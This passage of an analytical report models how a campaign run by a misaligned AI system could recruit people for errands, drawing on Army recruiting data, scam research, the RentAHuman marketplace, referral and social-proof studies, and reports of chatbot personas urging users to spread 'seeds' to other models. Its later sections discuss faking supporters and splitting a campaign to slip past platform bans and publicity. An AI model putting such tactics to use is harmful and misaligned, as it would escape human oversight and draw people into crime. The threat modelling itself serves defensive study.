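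A campaign with expensive conversations may stop while many susceptible people remain. In one of Herley's examples, a success is worth nine times the cost of a failure. If one person in ten is susceptible, the most profitable strategy reaches 82% of the susceptible people. If one in a hundred is, it reaches only 34%, because finding more would mean wasting too much effort on people who aren't susceptible. A tenfold drop in the number of susceptible people therefore cuts the number of victims about 24-fold. A campaign faces the same problem once it or its rivals have recruited many of the susceptible people.

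Cognition and Culture's *Why do scammers persist in saying they are from Nigeria?* objects that Herley has no data on which emails succeed. Poorly funded beginners may just copy the Nigerian story because it is cheap and once worked. Most of these beginners might fail while a few scammers with better stories make the money. If so, the emails are poor evidence that scammers screen people on purpose. The romance-baiting interviews are better evidence, because insiders described dropping targets who had little money or rarely replied.

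### People who only sometimes say yes

The formula for a fixed pool assumes that susceptible people always agree and that everyone else always refuses. But someone might ignore a message on a busy day and answer a similar one a week later. If each of *S* people agrees with probability *q* each time the campaign contacts them, the yield becomes *S*(1 − e^(−*qn*/*N*)).

All three pools in this table produce one recruit per thousand contacts at the start.

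| Pool, out of a million people | Recruits from 1 million contacts | Recruits from 3 million contacts |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 people who always agree | 632 | 950 |
| 10,000 people who agree one time in ten | 952 | 2,592 |
| Everyone, one time in a thousand | 1,000 | 2,996 |

The phishing results described earlier look more like the bottom two rows than the top one, so the fixed-pool formula probably exaggerates how quickly recruitment declines for small, careless acts. But requests to commit a crime may divide people more sharply into those who might agree and those who never would.

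### What happens when the US Army adds recruiters

Armies provide some of the best data on recruiting people for something demanding. The elasticities described earlier, from studies published up to 2001, averaged 0.55 for the number of recruiters. Estimates from newer studies of the US Army are mostly similar. Asch (2019), in *Navigating Current and Emerging Army Recruiting Challenges*, puts the typical estimate at about 0.5 for "high-quality" recruits, meaning those who finished high school and scored in the top half on an aptitude test.

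| Years of data | Elasticity for Army recruiters |
|---|---|
| 1989–1997 | 0.41 |
| 1989–2003 | 0.53 |
| 1996–2005 | 0.47 when adding recruiters, 0.62 when cutting them |
| 2000–2008 | 0.57 to 0.63 |
| 2012–2015 | 0.15 to 0.60 |

The Army increased its recruiters from 5,100 in 2004 to almost 7,700 in 2009, according to Warner's *The Effect of the Civilian Economy on Recruiting and Retention*, a survey of research for the Pentagon's review of military pay. At an elasticity of 0.47, 50 percent more recruiters would bring in only about 20 percent more high-quality recruits if nothing else changed.

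The Army running out of willing people is only one possible cause of this. Warner notes that new recruiters need time to learn the job, while cuts usually remove the most experienced ones, which would explain why cutting recruiters has a larger effect than adding them. The wide range for 2012–2015 comes from *Resources Required to Meet the U.S. Army's Enlisted Recruiting Requirements* (Knapp, Orvis and colleagues, 2018). According to Asch, the figure depends partly on whether the Army raises its recruitment targets when it adds recruiters. Copies of an AI recruiter would need no training, and no targets to keep them working hard, so the number of recruits per copy might fall less as copies are added.

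The elasticity also changes over time. Calkins, Wenger and colleagues (2025), in *An Integrated Model of Recruiting Resources*, found that recruiters were less effective in 2019–2022 than in 2012–2018. They couldn't explain the decline or say whether it would last. They also found that television advertising had almost stopped working, while digital advertising had become the cheapest way to gain recruits. A recruiter who measured only the response to television advertising might mistake a fall in viewing for a lack of people left to recruit.

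The Army also struggles partly because it is selective. Warner writes that it can usually find enough recruits below the "high-quality" standard, whatever the state of the job market, because the military takes only about 2% of the eligible people in that group. An AI that needs someone to collect a parcel doesn't need a recruit with good exam results. The Army can also enlarge its pool by relaxing its rules. About 77% of Americans aged 17 to 24 can't join the military without a waiver, according to *The Recruiting Surge Was Engineered* (2026).

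Asking people in advance whether they would join is a bad way to measure the pool of potential recruits. Fewer than one in ten young Americans say they will definitely or probably serve in the military. Asch cites research that used surveys from 1995 to 2003 and estimated that about 39% of those who expected to join did so, compared with about 7% of everyone else. But the second group was so much larger that it supplied two thirds of recruits.

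### A few thousand Islamic State supporters

A campaign that wants people who already support an extreme cause can have a tiny pool to recruit from. In 2015, Berger and Perez estimated that someone searching Twitter by hand could usually find fewer than 1,000 accounts belonging to English-speaking Islamic State supporters. Analysing who followed whom raised the total to about 2,500, and it never exceeded 3,000.

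These figures are for accounts, and there were probably fewer people, since the four users whom Berger and Perez studied in detail each ran several accounts at once. Suspensions also kept the network from growing. But the count would have missed sympathisers who kept their views to themselves, some of whom might have acted if asked.

The supporters mostly followed and talked to one another, so a recruiter who found the first few could easily find the rest. If one in ten would carry out a request, contacting all 2,500 account holders could produce 250 recruits. Recruitment would look very efficient in a pilot and then nearly stop, because another million messages to the rest of Twitter might add very few people.

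### Applicants on RentAHuman

RentAHuman, the marketplace where AI agents can hire people, had the opposite problem, too little work for the people who had signed up. *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* analysed the 303 listings publicly visible on February 20, 2026, about two weeks after the first appeared. Many listings wanted more than one worker, and together they offered 12,049 places, while the site claimed to have 539,000 registered workers. The median price was $25 per worker.

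The paper's text gives a total of 50,953 applications, but the figures in one of its tables add up to only 29,953. Either way, there were at least two applications for every place. The median listing had 29 applications, while one had 7,815. A worker could apply for many jobs, so there were presumably fewer applicants than applications.

Very few of these applications led to a recorded hire. Only 295 places were filled, about 2.4% of those on offer, and 35 of the 37 jobs marked as completed had no recorded hires. The paper mistakenly states in one sentence that 97% of listings were at least partly filled, because it divides 295 filled *places* by 303 *listings*.

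Recorded hires may undercount recruits. One researcher applied for a job that involved following an Instagram page, followed it and sent a screenshot as proof. Nobody accepted the application or paid, but the poster still got the follow. The researchers suspect that this happens often, though they tested only one listing. Other posters may have closed their listings without getting anyone to do the task.

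The researchers classed only about 50 of the 303 listings as abusive, and two thirds of all listings came through the ordinary website, where the poster was probably a person. People still applied for the abusive work. One listing, which the researchers regard as typical of recruitment for money laundering, offered $150 for each verified account that a worker opened on a financial platform and drew 35 applications. Another, which asked for help with the one-time codes that protect online accounts, drew 79. Some applicants may not have understood what the work was for, and an application is only an offer to do it.

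On this evidence, a campaign paying people to run a harmless-looking errand would run out of money long before it ran out of workers. At $25 each, 1,000 recruits would cost $25,000 and 10,000 would cost $250,000. However, everyone on RentAHuman had gone there looking for work. A campaign that texts strangers would recruit far fewer people per contact, and the listings give no estimate of how many.

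### Pools that refill

People become susceptible when their lives change. Someone who would have deleted a job offer in March may answer it in May after being laid off. In the studies Asch reviews, young people with low wages or no job were more likely to enlist, and most recent estimates imply that a 10% rise in the unemployment rate brings the Army 1% to 4% more high-quality recruits.

Suppose that in the population of a million, 5% of the susceptible people lose interest each month and 50 others become susceptible. Without a campaign, the pool stays at 1,000. If a campaign makes *k* random contacts a month, the pool shrinks to 1,000 × 0.05/(0.05 + *k*/*N*) people, at which point it gains as many people as it loses.

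| Contacts per month | Susceptible people left | Recruits per month |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 833 | 8 |
| 100,000 | 333 | 33 |
| 1,000,000 | 48 | 48 |

Making a hundred times as many contacts a month brings only about six times as many recruits, and no campaign can keep recruiting more than 50 people a month. But a campaign that stays at the same pace can continue indefinitely, and its total grows almost in proportion to time. A million contacts in one month would bring about 640 recruits, while the same million spread over 100 months would bring about 860, but the slower campaign would give platforms and police more than eight years to find it.

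### Pools that widen

Better personalisation could make more people susceptible. In one example from Herley's model, splitting susceptible people into 20 groups that each require a different attack leaves the attacker with 17 times fewer victims, because each group is too sparse to be worth much effort. An AI that could write 20 stories as easily as one, and guess which to send to whom, would avoid much of this loss.

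Evidence from human recruiters suggests smaller gains. Asch reports that Army recruiters who work in their home state are 3.3% more productive than similar colleagues posted elsewhere, and that African American recruiters are up to 4% more productive than white recruiters at signing high-quality recruits in areas with large Black populations. These figures may understate what an AI could gain, because it can adapt far more than its apparent background. Even so, if personalisation doubled the susceptible pool from the start, it would double recruitment at every campaign size and leave the shape of the curve unchanged.

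Adding languages, by contrast, increases the number of people a campaign can reach. A million random contacts bring 632 recruits from one population of a million, but 952 if the campaign spreads those contacts over ten such populations. Translation takes an AI almost no effort, so a campaign could keep moving to new languages before it ran low on susceptible people in any one of them. These populations may overlap, though. At least 15.6% of the accounts on the Islamic State list that Berger and Perez followed used Twitter in Indonesian, and the English-speaking and Indonesian-speaking networks overlapped heavily.

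Payment can win over people whom persuasion alone would not. Asch reports that in studies of the Army, raising military pay by 10% relative to civilian pay brings in 7% to 11.5% more high-quality recruits. One-off bonuses have a much smaller effect, and doubling them adds only 4% to 17%. In a 1980s experiment, bonuses had a similarly small effect on total enlistment but raised it by 32% to 42% in the jobs that offered them, so much of the money went to people who would have joined anyway and only changed which job they chose. An AI campaign that paid extra for one errand might likewise draw workers away from its other errands.

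Higher pay also makes a campaign's costs grow faster than its number of recruits. If 10% more pay attracts about 10% more people, doubling the number of recruits means paying everyone twice as much, which quadruples the total cost. A campaign that recruited 1,000 people at $25 each would spend $25,000, while one that needed 2,000 would have to pay $50 each and spend $100,000. On RentAHuman, where applications already outnumbered places, a campaign offering harmless errands could probably recruit many more people before it had to raise its pay.

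## Recruits who recruit others, and social proof

Recruits can help a campaign grow as well as carry out its tasks. A recruit may bring in a friend, which is called *referral*. On its own, referral tends to multiply recruitment by the same factor at every campaign size. Once enough people have joined, strangers may also join because many others appear to have done so. This is called *social proof*, and it can make the number of recruits grow faster than the number of contacts.

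### How referral multiplies recruits

The *referral rate*, *m*, is the average number of further recruits that each recruit brings in. If a campaign makes *n* contacts and each has probability *p* of producing a recruit directly, it gets *pn* direct recruits. They bring in *mpn* people, who bring in *m*²*pn* more, and so on. When *m* is below 1, each round is smaller than the one before, and the total is

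*pn*(1 + *m* + *m*² + …) = *pn*/(1 − *m*)

If one in every thousand contacts directly produces a recruit, 10,000 contacts produce 10 recruits without referral, 20 if each recruit brings in an average of 0.5 others (*m* = 0.5), and 100 if *m* is 0.9. A million contacts produce 1,000, 2,000 and 10,000 recruits respectively, as long as there are enough susceptible people. Referral can therefore double recruitment or multiply it by ten, but the number of recruits still grows in proportion to the number of contacts.

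Small changes in *m* matter much more when it is close to 1. Going from 0.5 to 0.6 adds a quarter to the total, while going from 0.9 to 0.95 doubles it. Luck also matters more. If *m* is 0.9 and recruits bring in friends independently and at random, ten direct recruits lead to 100 recruits on average, but with a standard deviation of about 95. A small pilot would therefore be a poor guide to the results of a large campaign.

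Yield grows faster than the number of contacts if *m* rises as the campaign grows. If *m* were 0.5 at 10,000 contacts and 0.8 at a million, a hundred times as many contacts would produce 250 times as many recruits (5,000 instead of 20).

If *m* is above 1, each round is larger than the last. Suppose a campaign makes 10,000 contacts a month and gets 10 direct recruits from them, and every recruit brings in 1.5 others the following month. The campaign has about 296 recruits after five months and 3,200 after ten, so doubling its contacts multiplies its recruits by nearly 11. If it stopped contacting people after five months, it would still reach about 2,900 recruits by the tenth. This growth continues until the susceptible pool runs short.

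### What missionaries' records show

Some of the best-known figures on recruiting through friends come from Mormon missionaries. According to *The Basis of Mormon Success* (Stark, 1998), church records show that one cold call in a thousand led to a conversion, compared with half of the arranged meetings in the home of the person's Mormon friend or relative.

The friend didn't cause all of that difference. Stark explains that friends and relatives have often already interested these people in the church by the time missionaries meet them, so the 50% is a success rate for people near the end of the process, like the share of people who signed a petition after talking to an AI. Members also know whom to suggest. When they gave missionaries a name, about 7% of those people converted if the missionaries didn't mention who had suggested them, and 8% if they did. Mentioning the member added so little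 that most of the improvement over cold calls in these cases seems to come from better targeting.

A high success rate also doesn't mean a high referral rate, because members may rarely invite anyone. Stark counts 304,808 adult converts in 1993, when the church had roughly 8.8 million members, about one convert for every 29 members. Even if members had brought in every convert, the average member would have needed 29 years to bring in one. At that rate, a recruit who stayed with a campaign for a month would bring in about 0.003 others. Joining a church is a much bigger commitment than collecting a parcel, so referrals for errands could be much faster.

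The church's membership figures also allow a rough check on whether *m* rises with size. If it did, percentage growth should have risen as the church got bigger. Membership grew by 80% from 1840 to 1845 but by only 22% from 1990 to 1995, and five-year growth in the twentieth century varied between about 9% and 42% without a steady rise. Births, wars and missions to new countries also affect these percentages, so they can't rule out a small increase in *m*, but they show no sign that the church recruited better simply because it was larger.

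### Measuring the referral rate

Once a campaign's referrals have stopped, *m* equals the share of recruits who came through another recruit. Every referred recruit has one recruiter, so dividing the number of referred recruits by the total number of recruits gives the average number that each recruit brought in. If 40 of 100 recruits came through others, *m* is 0.4.

Marc Sageman studied the global Salafi jihad, the violent movement that includes al-Qaeda, and found that 83% of members had joined through some kind of social tie (cited in Everton's *Networks and Religion*, a review of research on religious groups). If existing members had recruited all of these people, *m* would be 0.83 and referral would multiply recruitment by about six.

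That is probably too high for a campaign run by strangers online. Two friends who join together have a social tie, but neither necessarily recruited the other. Some people with a friend in the movement would have joined without one. The movement also asked for a dangerous commitment, which may depend on trust between friends much more than a quick errand does.

Respondent-driven sampling, a method for studying hard-to-reach groups such as people who inject drugs, could measure *m* more directly. Participants receive a few coupons to give to people they know, numbered so that researchers can trace who recruited whom. Researchers normally pay participants for each successful referral and limit their coupons, so the measured rate depends on both the payment and the limit. It would best resemble the rate in a campaign that pays for referrals, as the fake consulting emails described earlier promised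 to do.

Referral isn't always the main way people are recruited. Everton mentions a study of illegal house churches in China that found they recruited many members from outside their social networks, although other researchers dispute this. In *Sects & Stats*, Lewis (2014) uses data on several new religions to show that personal networks are not always the most common first contact for converts. He adds that a movement's main source of converts can change as it develops. A referral rate measured among the first hundred recruits may therefore not apply to the next thousand.

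### Recruits who have no one to bring

The people who are easiest to recruit may refer few others. In the scam survey described earlier, victims were somewhat lonelier than people who had escaped. *Extracting Social Scientific Models from Mormon History* argues that movements which befriend isolated people grow very slowly, because such recruits seldom connect them to other potential converts. It adds that such a movement must keep befriending outsiders while more and more of its members lack the social skills to do so.

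Cutting recruits off from their friends also keeps them from recruiting those friends. Everton describes research by David Snow and colleagues, who found that most social movements recruited through personal ties. The exception was the Hare Krishnas, who required members to sever ties with outsiders and so had no outside friends to recruit. Stark similarly argues that a successful religious movement needs strong friendships among its members while remaining open to friendships with outsiders. A romance-baiting scammer who persuades a target to tell nobody prevents others from warning the target, but also gives up any referrals.

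Friends and relatives also keep people from leaving. In a doomsday group that Everton describes, 14% of the leaders' close relatives quit, compared with 25% of people related to those relatives and two thirds of those with no family in the group. Referred recruits might therefore be more useful to a campaign that needs the same people for months, even if *m* is low.

Paid recruits have reasons both for and against referring others. On RentAHuman, where applications far outnumber places, a worker who told a friend about a job would gain a competitor. A referral bonus could outweigh that, but it would add to the campaign's costs. Other jobs are easier to do with someone else, which gives a recruit a reason to bring in a friend. Danylo, the teenager in Kyiv, heard about the arson job from a friend who needed his help, though one case can't show how often this happens.

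Referral also avoids some of the frictions a campaign faces when it sends messages itself. When a recruit talks to a classmate in person, WhatsApp can't ban the campaign's account for the conversation, and the AI provider never sees it.

### How one person can stop a crowd

Whether social proof recruits someone depends on how many others they need to see join first. Granovetter (1978), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, calls this number the person's *threshold*. Someone with a threshold of 0 acts even if nobody else does, while someone with a threshold of 5 waits until five others have acted.

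In a hypothetical group chat, ten people are each invited to join a protest. Each person has a threshold, which is the number of others who must join before they will, and the thresholds are 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 9. The first person joins without waiting for anyone. That is enough for the second, the two of them are enough for the third, and so on until all ten have joined. If the second person's threshold were 2 instead of 1, the first person would still join, but nobody would follow because everyone else would be waiting for at least two people.

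The two groups are almost identical, yet one produces ten recruits and the other produces one. In Granovetter's own example, 100 people are on the edge of a riot, and the same change to one person's threshold reduces the number of rioters from 100 to one. An observer would probably mistake the first crowd for radicals and the second for solid citizens watching a troublemaker.

To find the share of a crowd that eventually joins, let *F*(*x*) be the share of people whose threshold is no higher than *x*, with thresholds now expressed as shares of the crowd. If a share *r* has joined at one moment, *F*(*r*) will have joined by the next. The process stops when *F*(*r*) = *r*. In one of Granovetter's examples, thresholds in a crowd of 100 follow a bell curve around an average of 25. As the standard deviation increases towards about 12.2, the final number of rioters rises gradually to about six,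 then jumps to nearly 100 just past that point.

Thresholds can make a recruitment campaign's yield rise much faster than its number of contacts over a narrow range. Suppose 100 people all have a threshold of ten. If the campaign persuades nine of them directly, it has nine recruits. Persuading a tenth brings in the other 90. After that, yield stays flat because no one in the group is left to recruit.

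A campaign spread over many groups would blur these jumps, because each group reaches its tipping point at a different time or never does. Granovetter shows how much chance can matter by drawing random crowds of 100 from a city where 1% of people have a threshold of 0%, 1% have a threshold of 1%, and so on. About 37% of such crowds contain nobody willing to start, and another 14% contain one such person but nobody with a threshold of 1%. More than half of the crowds end with zero or one rioter, even though everyone would riot in a crowd with exactly the city's mix of thresholds.

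Real people don't follow their thresholds this strictly. Macy and Evtushenko (2020), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, simulated crowds whose members occasionally join before their threshold is met or hold back after it. With Granovetter's bell curve of thresholds at the critical point, about a quarter of the crowds of 100 reached nearly everyone when members followed their thresholds exactly, and the rest failed. When members had an average 3% chance of deviating from their thresholds, participation in crowds of 100 approached 100%. Crowds of 1,000 got there faster, while crowds of ten stayed unpredictable. Larger crowds have more people who might join early and so fill a gap in the thresholds that would otherwise stop others from joining.

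This may help a large campaign do better than a small one, but it comes from a simulation in which everyone can see the whole crowd. The effect also depends on whether people respond to the number who have joined or the proportion. If 500 participants are convincing wherever they live, a campaign becomes more persuasive as it grows. But if people want to see 5% of their own town taking part, a campaign that expands from one town to ten with the same participation rate gains no social proof.

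### Experiments with visible numbers

*Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (Salganik, Dodds and Watts, 2006) reports an experiment on how visible download counts affect which songs people choose. The 14,341 participants, mostly from a website for teenagers, could listen to 48 unknown songs and download any they liked. Some saw only the names of the songs and bands. The others also saw how often earlier participants had downloaded each song. The researchers randomly divided this second group into eight "worlds", each with its own download counts, so they could watch the same market develop eight times.

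When people could see the counts, popular songs became more popular and unpopular ones less so, and the winners differed more between worlds. Both effects were stronger in a second experiment that listed the songs in order of popularity. Quality still mattered, since the best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any result was possible for the rest.

The experiment is good evidence that people respond to visible download counts, but it measured how downloads were split between songs. The published results don't show whether the counts increased total downloads. Showing how many people have joined a campaign could similarly draw helpers away from less popular campaigns without increasing the total number of helpers. An AI recruiter with no serious rivals would then gain little from showing its numbers. Downloading a free song is also easy and harmless, so the result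 may not carry over to harder or riskier requests.

*The Spread of Behavior in an Online Social Network Experiment* (Centola, 2010) measured how many people registered for a health website. Centola gave 1,528 volunteers anonymous profiles and assigned each of them six or eight "health buddies", whom they couldn't contact. Whenever someone registered, their buddies received an email inviting them to register too. In half of the networks, a person's buddies were often one another's buddies. In the other half, Centola rewired the connections at random, so buddies rarely had buddies in common.

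Each of the 12 networks started with a single source of messages. After three weeks, an average of 54% of people in the clustered networks had registered, compared with 38% in the random ones, and registration spread more than four times as fast. People were significantly more likely to register after a second message than after the first, and a third message also helped, though by less. Further messages had no detectable effect, possibly because so few people received that many.

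Repeated encouragement from different people can therefore make someone more likely to act. One starting point in a network of about 100 people led to dozens of registrations, a very long chain of referrals. But software sent every invitation, so the experiment didn't test the hardest part of referral, getting recruits to ask their friends. The participants had also come from health websites and were joining a health forum. Centola's networks had no more than 144 people, so he couldn't test what would happen in a campaign of a million contacts.

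Friends may influence people more than strangers do. Granovetter gives the example of someone who will join a riot once half of the crowd has. Only 48 of the 100 people present have joined, but they include 15 of her 20 friends in the crowd. If she counts each friend twice, the proportion becomes 63 out of 120, or 52.5%, and she joins. A campaign could likewise look much larger to someone whose friends are involved than to everyone else.

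### Chatbot users who spread personas

The closest AI example of referral involves chatbot personas that no recruiter designed. *The Rise of Parasitic AI* (Lopez, 2025) describes users who formed intense relationships with a persona that emerged in their chatbot conversations. The persona would then start a project with the user. Many projects involved posting "seeds", short prompts meant to bring out similar personas in other people's chatbots. Users also moved their persona to other companies' models, often at the AI's suggestion.

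A user who posts a seed because the persona asked is a recruit, and a recruit whose post leads another user to do the same has made a referral. According to CivAI's *Parasitic AI*, a summary of these cases, about 30% of them led to a project. Users also replied to one another with text copied from their chatbots so that the two AIs could exchange messages. One user joked on Reddit that people were serving as "copy and paste bots".

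This share can't serve as a recruitment rate for chatbot users in general. *On Lopez's "The Rise of Parasitic AI"* (2026), a response that disputes two of the research's claims, describes the evidence as a year of public material from people with sustained and often pathological attachments to chatbot personas. Someone who chatted with a persona for a week and lost interest would probably leave no such material. The collection favours the people most inclined to post, who are also the most inclined to spread seeds. The response still calls the research valuable because nobody else had studied the phenomenon in such depth.

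The cases also aren't enough to estimate *m*. Posting a seed is an attempt at referral, and counting successes would require knowing how many people tried the prompt, developed a persona and then acted for it. If 30% of users posted seeds, those who did would have to recruit more than three others each, on average, for *m* to exceed 1.

Similar personas could appear without spreading from person to person, because a change to a product that millions of people use might produce thousands of them within weeks. Lopez traces the vast majority of the cases to ChatGPT 4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024, but found almost nothing like them before January 2025. To separate the effect of a product change from referral, researchers could compare users who had seen a seed with similar users of the same model who hadn't.

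Even so, the cases show that a chatbot can get some people to publish material and spread it to other services without paying them or relying on a human organiser. Recruitment by a misaligned AI system could start with people like these. The number of recruits might then depend more on how many people use the model than on how many others each recruit brings in.

### Can a simulated crowd replace a real one?

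AI makes it easy to invent supporters. One system can run many accounts that agree with each other, describe errands they have supposedly done and congratulate newcomers. Participants in the music experiment saw only a number beside each song, and those in Centola's networks knew their buddies only through emails, so neither group could check that anyone had really downloaded a song or registered. False numbers might well have had a similar effect, at least for actions as easy as these.

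Faking a large following would raise a campaign's recruitment rate from the start, whereas building one would raise it gradually. Suppose that appearing to have a large following doubles the chance that people agree. A campaign that has to attract real followers starts with one recruit per thousand contacts and moves towards two as it grows, so for a while its recruits increase faster than its contacts. A campaign that fakes its following can get two per thousand from the start. It has more recruits at every size, but their number only grows in proportion to its contacts.

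Fake accounts also have to reach real people to serve as social proof. The operators behind the campaign against Sanae Takaichi claimed to have thousands of fake accounts, yet most of the tweets OpenAI found had no engagement. Fake accounts that support one another also give a platform more links to trace.

A real crowd can protect people taking a risky action, which fake supporters can't do. Granovetter explains that joining a riot gets safer as it grows, because the police are less likely to arrest any one person. Someone who has read a hundred enthusiastic posts and arrives at an empty street faces the risk alone. He may leave, and anyone who was waiting for him to join may leave too. In other kinds of work, numbers provide no safety. A courier carrying stolen money is no safer when there are a thousand others, and may be in more danger if they have attracted police attention.

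Friendship is harder to fake than popularity, but a chatbot might manage it given several weeks. In Gressel and colleagues' small trial, participants trusted the AI more than the human partner. A simulated friend could recommend an errand like a real one, but unlike the Mormon members, it would not know which of the target's acquaintances to approach next. The best test would randomly assign people to see a real following, a simulated one or none, then ask everyone to take the same action and compare how many in each group did.

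### What holds referral and social proof back

Campaigns that ask for illegal acts usually have to hide how many people they have recruited. When Russian handlers divide a bombing among Ukrainians who don't know one another, the participants can't encourage each other or see how many others have agreed. A campaign that organises a public event can show how many people have signed up, though a sign-up page with only eight names might put people off.

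Referrals also overlap, because friends tend to share friends. Two recruits from the same football team may both ask the same goalkeeper. If a fifth of the people in a social circle who would say yes have already joined, and recruits ask people at random, a referral rate of 0.9 falls to 0.72 and the multiplier drops from 10 to about 3.6. This can happen in one circle while the campaign has reached few people in the rest of the population. The English-speaking Islamic State supporters on Twitter mostly followed one another, so their referral rate would have fallen quickly.

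Centola's results suggest that overlapping circles can also help a campaign. If people need to hear from two or three friends before they act, overlap provides the repetition, and the goalkeeper agrees after the second request. That request is wasted if one is enough. Overlap should therefore hurt a campaign that offers easy money for a simple errand more than one that asks for a commitment people are nervous about making alone.

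Every added recruit could change their mind and report the campaign, and a referred recruit can name the friend who brought them in. With a referral rate of 0.9, each direct recruit leads to a chain of ten people on average, including the first. If each of ten people had an independent 1% chance of going to the police, there would be nearly a 10% chance that at least one did. Investigators could then trace who recruited that person and whom that person recruited. Friends who refuse to join can also hurt the campaign by talking the recruit who approached them into quitting.

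Referral also magnifies any friction that makes people less willing to join, because the friction reduces both the number of direct recruits and the number each recruit brings in. In the table, publicity about a campaign of a million contacts makes everyone 10% less likely to agree, whether a stranger or a friend asks. The campaign of 10,000 contacts is too small to attract any publicity.

| Referral rate | 10,000 contacts | 1 million contacts, no publicity | 1 million contacts, with publicity |
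|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 1,000 | 900 |
| 0.5 | 20 | 2,000 | 1,636 |
| 0.9 | 100 | 10,000 | 4,737 |

Without referral, publicity reduces the large campaign's recruits by 10%. With a referral rate of 0.9, it reduces them by more than half, and a hundred times as many contacts bring only about 47 times as many recruits. The campaign with strong referral still recruits far more people than the other two at either size, but its recruitment falls furthest short of growing in proportion to contacts.

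## How the frictions combine, and how the shape could be measured

A real campaign would face blocked messages, warnings and a shrinking pool all at once, while its recruits brought in friends. A single formula can combine these effects:

Y(*n*) = [*pb*/(1 − *m*)] × *N*(1 − e^(−*hn*/*N*))/*h*

The part in square brackets is the number of recruits per contact at the start. *p* is the chance that a delivered message directly produces a recruit, *b* is the share of messages delivered, and 1/(1 − *m*) is the referral multiplier. The rest of the formula is the number of contacts, *n*, reduced by frictions that grow with the campaign. *N* is the number of people within reach, and *h* is the strength of those frictions. As *h* approaches zero, the reduced number of contacts approaches *n*, and yield becomes linear in *n*.

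Suppose *p* is 0.001, *b* is 0.7, *m* is 0.3 and *N* is a million. Three frictions contribute to *h*. Delivered messages use up susceptible people, which adds 0.7 because 70% of messages arrive. Warnings between friends add 0.3, as in the earlier example. Publicity and bans on linked accounts together add another 0.3. If each friction removes a share of what the others leave, their effects multiply, so their strengths add up to 1.3.

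The campaign then gets about 10 recruits from 10,000 contacts, 94 from 100,000 and 560 from a million. Blocking and referral cancel out, because 0.7/(1 − 0.3) = 1, so a small campaign gets almost exactly one recruit per thousand contacts. Growth is nearly linear up to 100,000 contacts, but the next tenfold increase in contacts brings only about six times as many recruits. Comparing only the two smaller campaigns would therefore show little of the slowdown.

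All of these inputs are illustrative. Nobody has measured *h* for a recruitment campaign, and the answer depends heavily on it.

### When the conclusion reverses

The table varies *h* and keeps the other inputs the same. The last column gives the referral rate that a campaign of a million contacts would need for its yield to be 100 times that of the smallest campaign, whose referral rate stays at 0.3.

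| *h* | 10,000 contacts | 100,000 contacts | 1 million contacts | Referral rate needed to keep pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 0.30 |
| 0.3 | 10 | 99 | 864 | 0.39 |
| 1.3 | 10 | 94 | 560 | 0.61 |
| 5 | 10 | 79 | 199 | 0.86 |

With *h* at 1.3, the referral rate has to double for yield to keep pace with contacts. If the referral rate rose to 0.8, perhaps because a large following persuaded people to invite their friends, a million contacts would produce about 1,960 recruits, and yield would be superlinear over that range. A high but constant referral rate wouldn't make yield superlinear.

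The formula makes two assumptions that favor referral. The first is that referred recruits come from outside the contacted pool, so none of them are people the campaign would have reached itself. The second is that warnings don't make friends less willing to join. If warnings and publicity cut the large campaign's referral rate to 0.15, it would get 461 recruits instead of 560.

The 0.7 for exhaustion assumes a fixed pool of people who always agree. If everyone instead has the same tiny chance of agreeing each time they are contacted, exhaustion almost disappears, *h* falls to about 0.6, and a million contacts produce roughly 750 recruits.

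Spreading the million contacts evenly over ten separate populations of a million people each would bring 938 recruits, provided warnings and publicity in one population didn't reach the others.

### Frictions that affect each other

The formula treats the frictions as independent, but one can trigger another. User reports help a platform find accounts to ban. A large wave of bans gives journalists a story, and people who read it become more alert and report more approaches, which leads to more bans. Parts of this sequence have occurred. For example, complaints from Indian agencies led WhatsApp to map whole scam networks.

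Suppose each report leads, through bans and news stories, to an average of 0.2 further reports. By the same arithmetic as referral, the total number of reports is multiplied by 1/(1 − 0.2) = 1.25. If that strengthens warnings, bans and publicity by a quarter, *h* rises from 1.3 to 1.45 and the million-contact campaign gets 528 recruits. If each report leads to 0.5 others, the campaign gets 448 recruits.

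The sequence may not start in campaigns below a certain size, because a newspaper is unlikely to write about a dozen banned accounts. Yield could then stay close to linear for longer than the formula predicts and bend more sharply afterwards, which would make a pilot even less informative.

Other interactions help the recruiter. A blocked message doesn't use up a susceptible person, and it gives nobody a reason to warn a friend. If platforms blocked half of the messages that now get through, the campaign of 10,000 contacts would lose half its recruits. The campaign of a million would lose only about a third, falling from 560 to 368, because its remaining messages would meet less resistance. Publicity can also reduce reporting if people get so used to odd offers that they simply delete them.

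### Splitting a campaign

Recruiters will respond to these frictions, for example by dividing a large campaign into several that appear unrelated. This weakens any friction that depends on someone connecting the approaches. A platform that finds one part may not find the rest, a journalist may see ten small oddities instead of one big story, and a warning about one pretext doesn't protect people from another.

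Splitting a campaign does not reduce exhaustion if the parts draw on the same people. Suppose the campaign of a million contacts is split into ten campaigns of 100,000, and warnings, bans and publicity affect only the part that caused them. The combined strength of these three frictions falls from 0.6 to 0.06, while exhaustion stays at 0.7. The ten campaigns then recruit about 700 people in total, compared with 560 for the single campaign and 938 for ten campaigns in separate populations.

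This is the best case for the recruiter, but some frictions remain. A recruiter running ten small campaigns can't point to one large following, and may have to learn separately for each campaign which messages work. Companies that share leads can still discover that the campaigns are connected. Warnings about the request itself, such as a request to move money for a stranger, apply to all ten.

*Spamalytics* (Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues, 2008) describes how spammers have repeatedly adapted to defences. They began sending through other people's hijacked computers after blacklists blocked known senders, and varied every message to get past filters that recognised repeated text. Filtering also led them to send more. The researchers think these defences changed how spammers work but did little to reduce the problem. A yield curve measured before such a change could be a poor guide to the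 curve afterwards.

### A spam campaign seen from the inside

Kanich and colleagues also give an unusually complete count of what happens to a mass campaign's messages. They studied Storm, a network of hijacked computers that sent spam. Some of these computers relayed the operators' instructions to the ones that sent the emails. The researchers ran eight of these relays and changed the links in the emails so that anyone who clicked reached a harmless copy of the spammers' website.

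One campaign advertised an online pharmacy. The other two, called Postcard and April Fool, tried to get people to run a program that supposedly displayed a greeting card.

| Stage | Pharmacy | Postcard | April Fool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addresses targeted | 347.6 million | 83.7 million | 40.1 million |
| Emails accepted by mail servers (estimate) | 82.7 million | 21.1 million | 10.1 million |
| Visits to the website | 10,522 | 3,827 | 2,721 |
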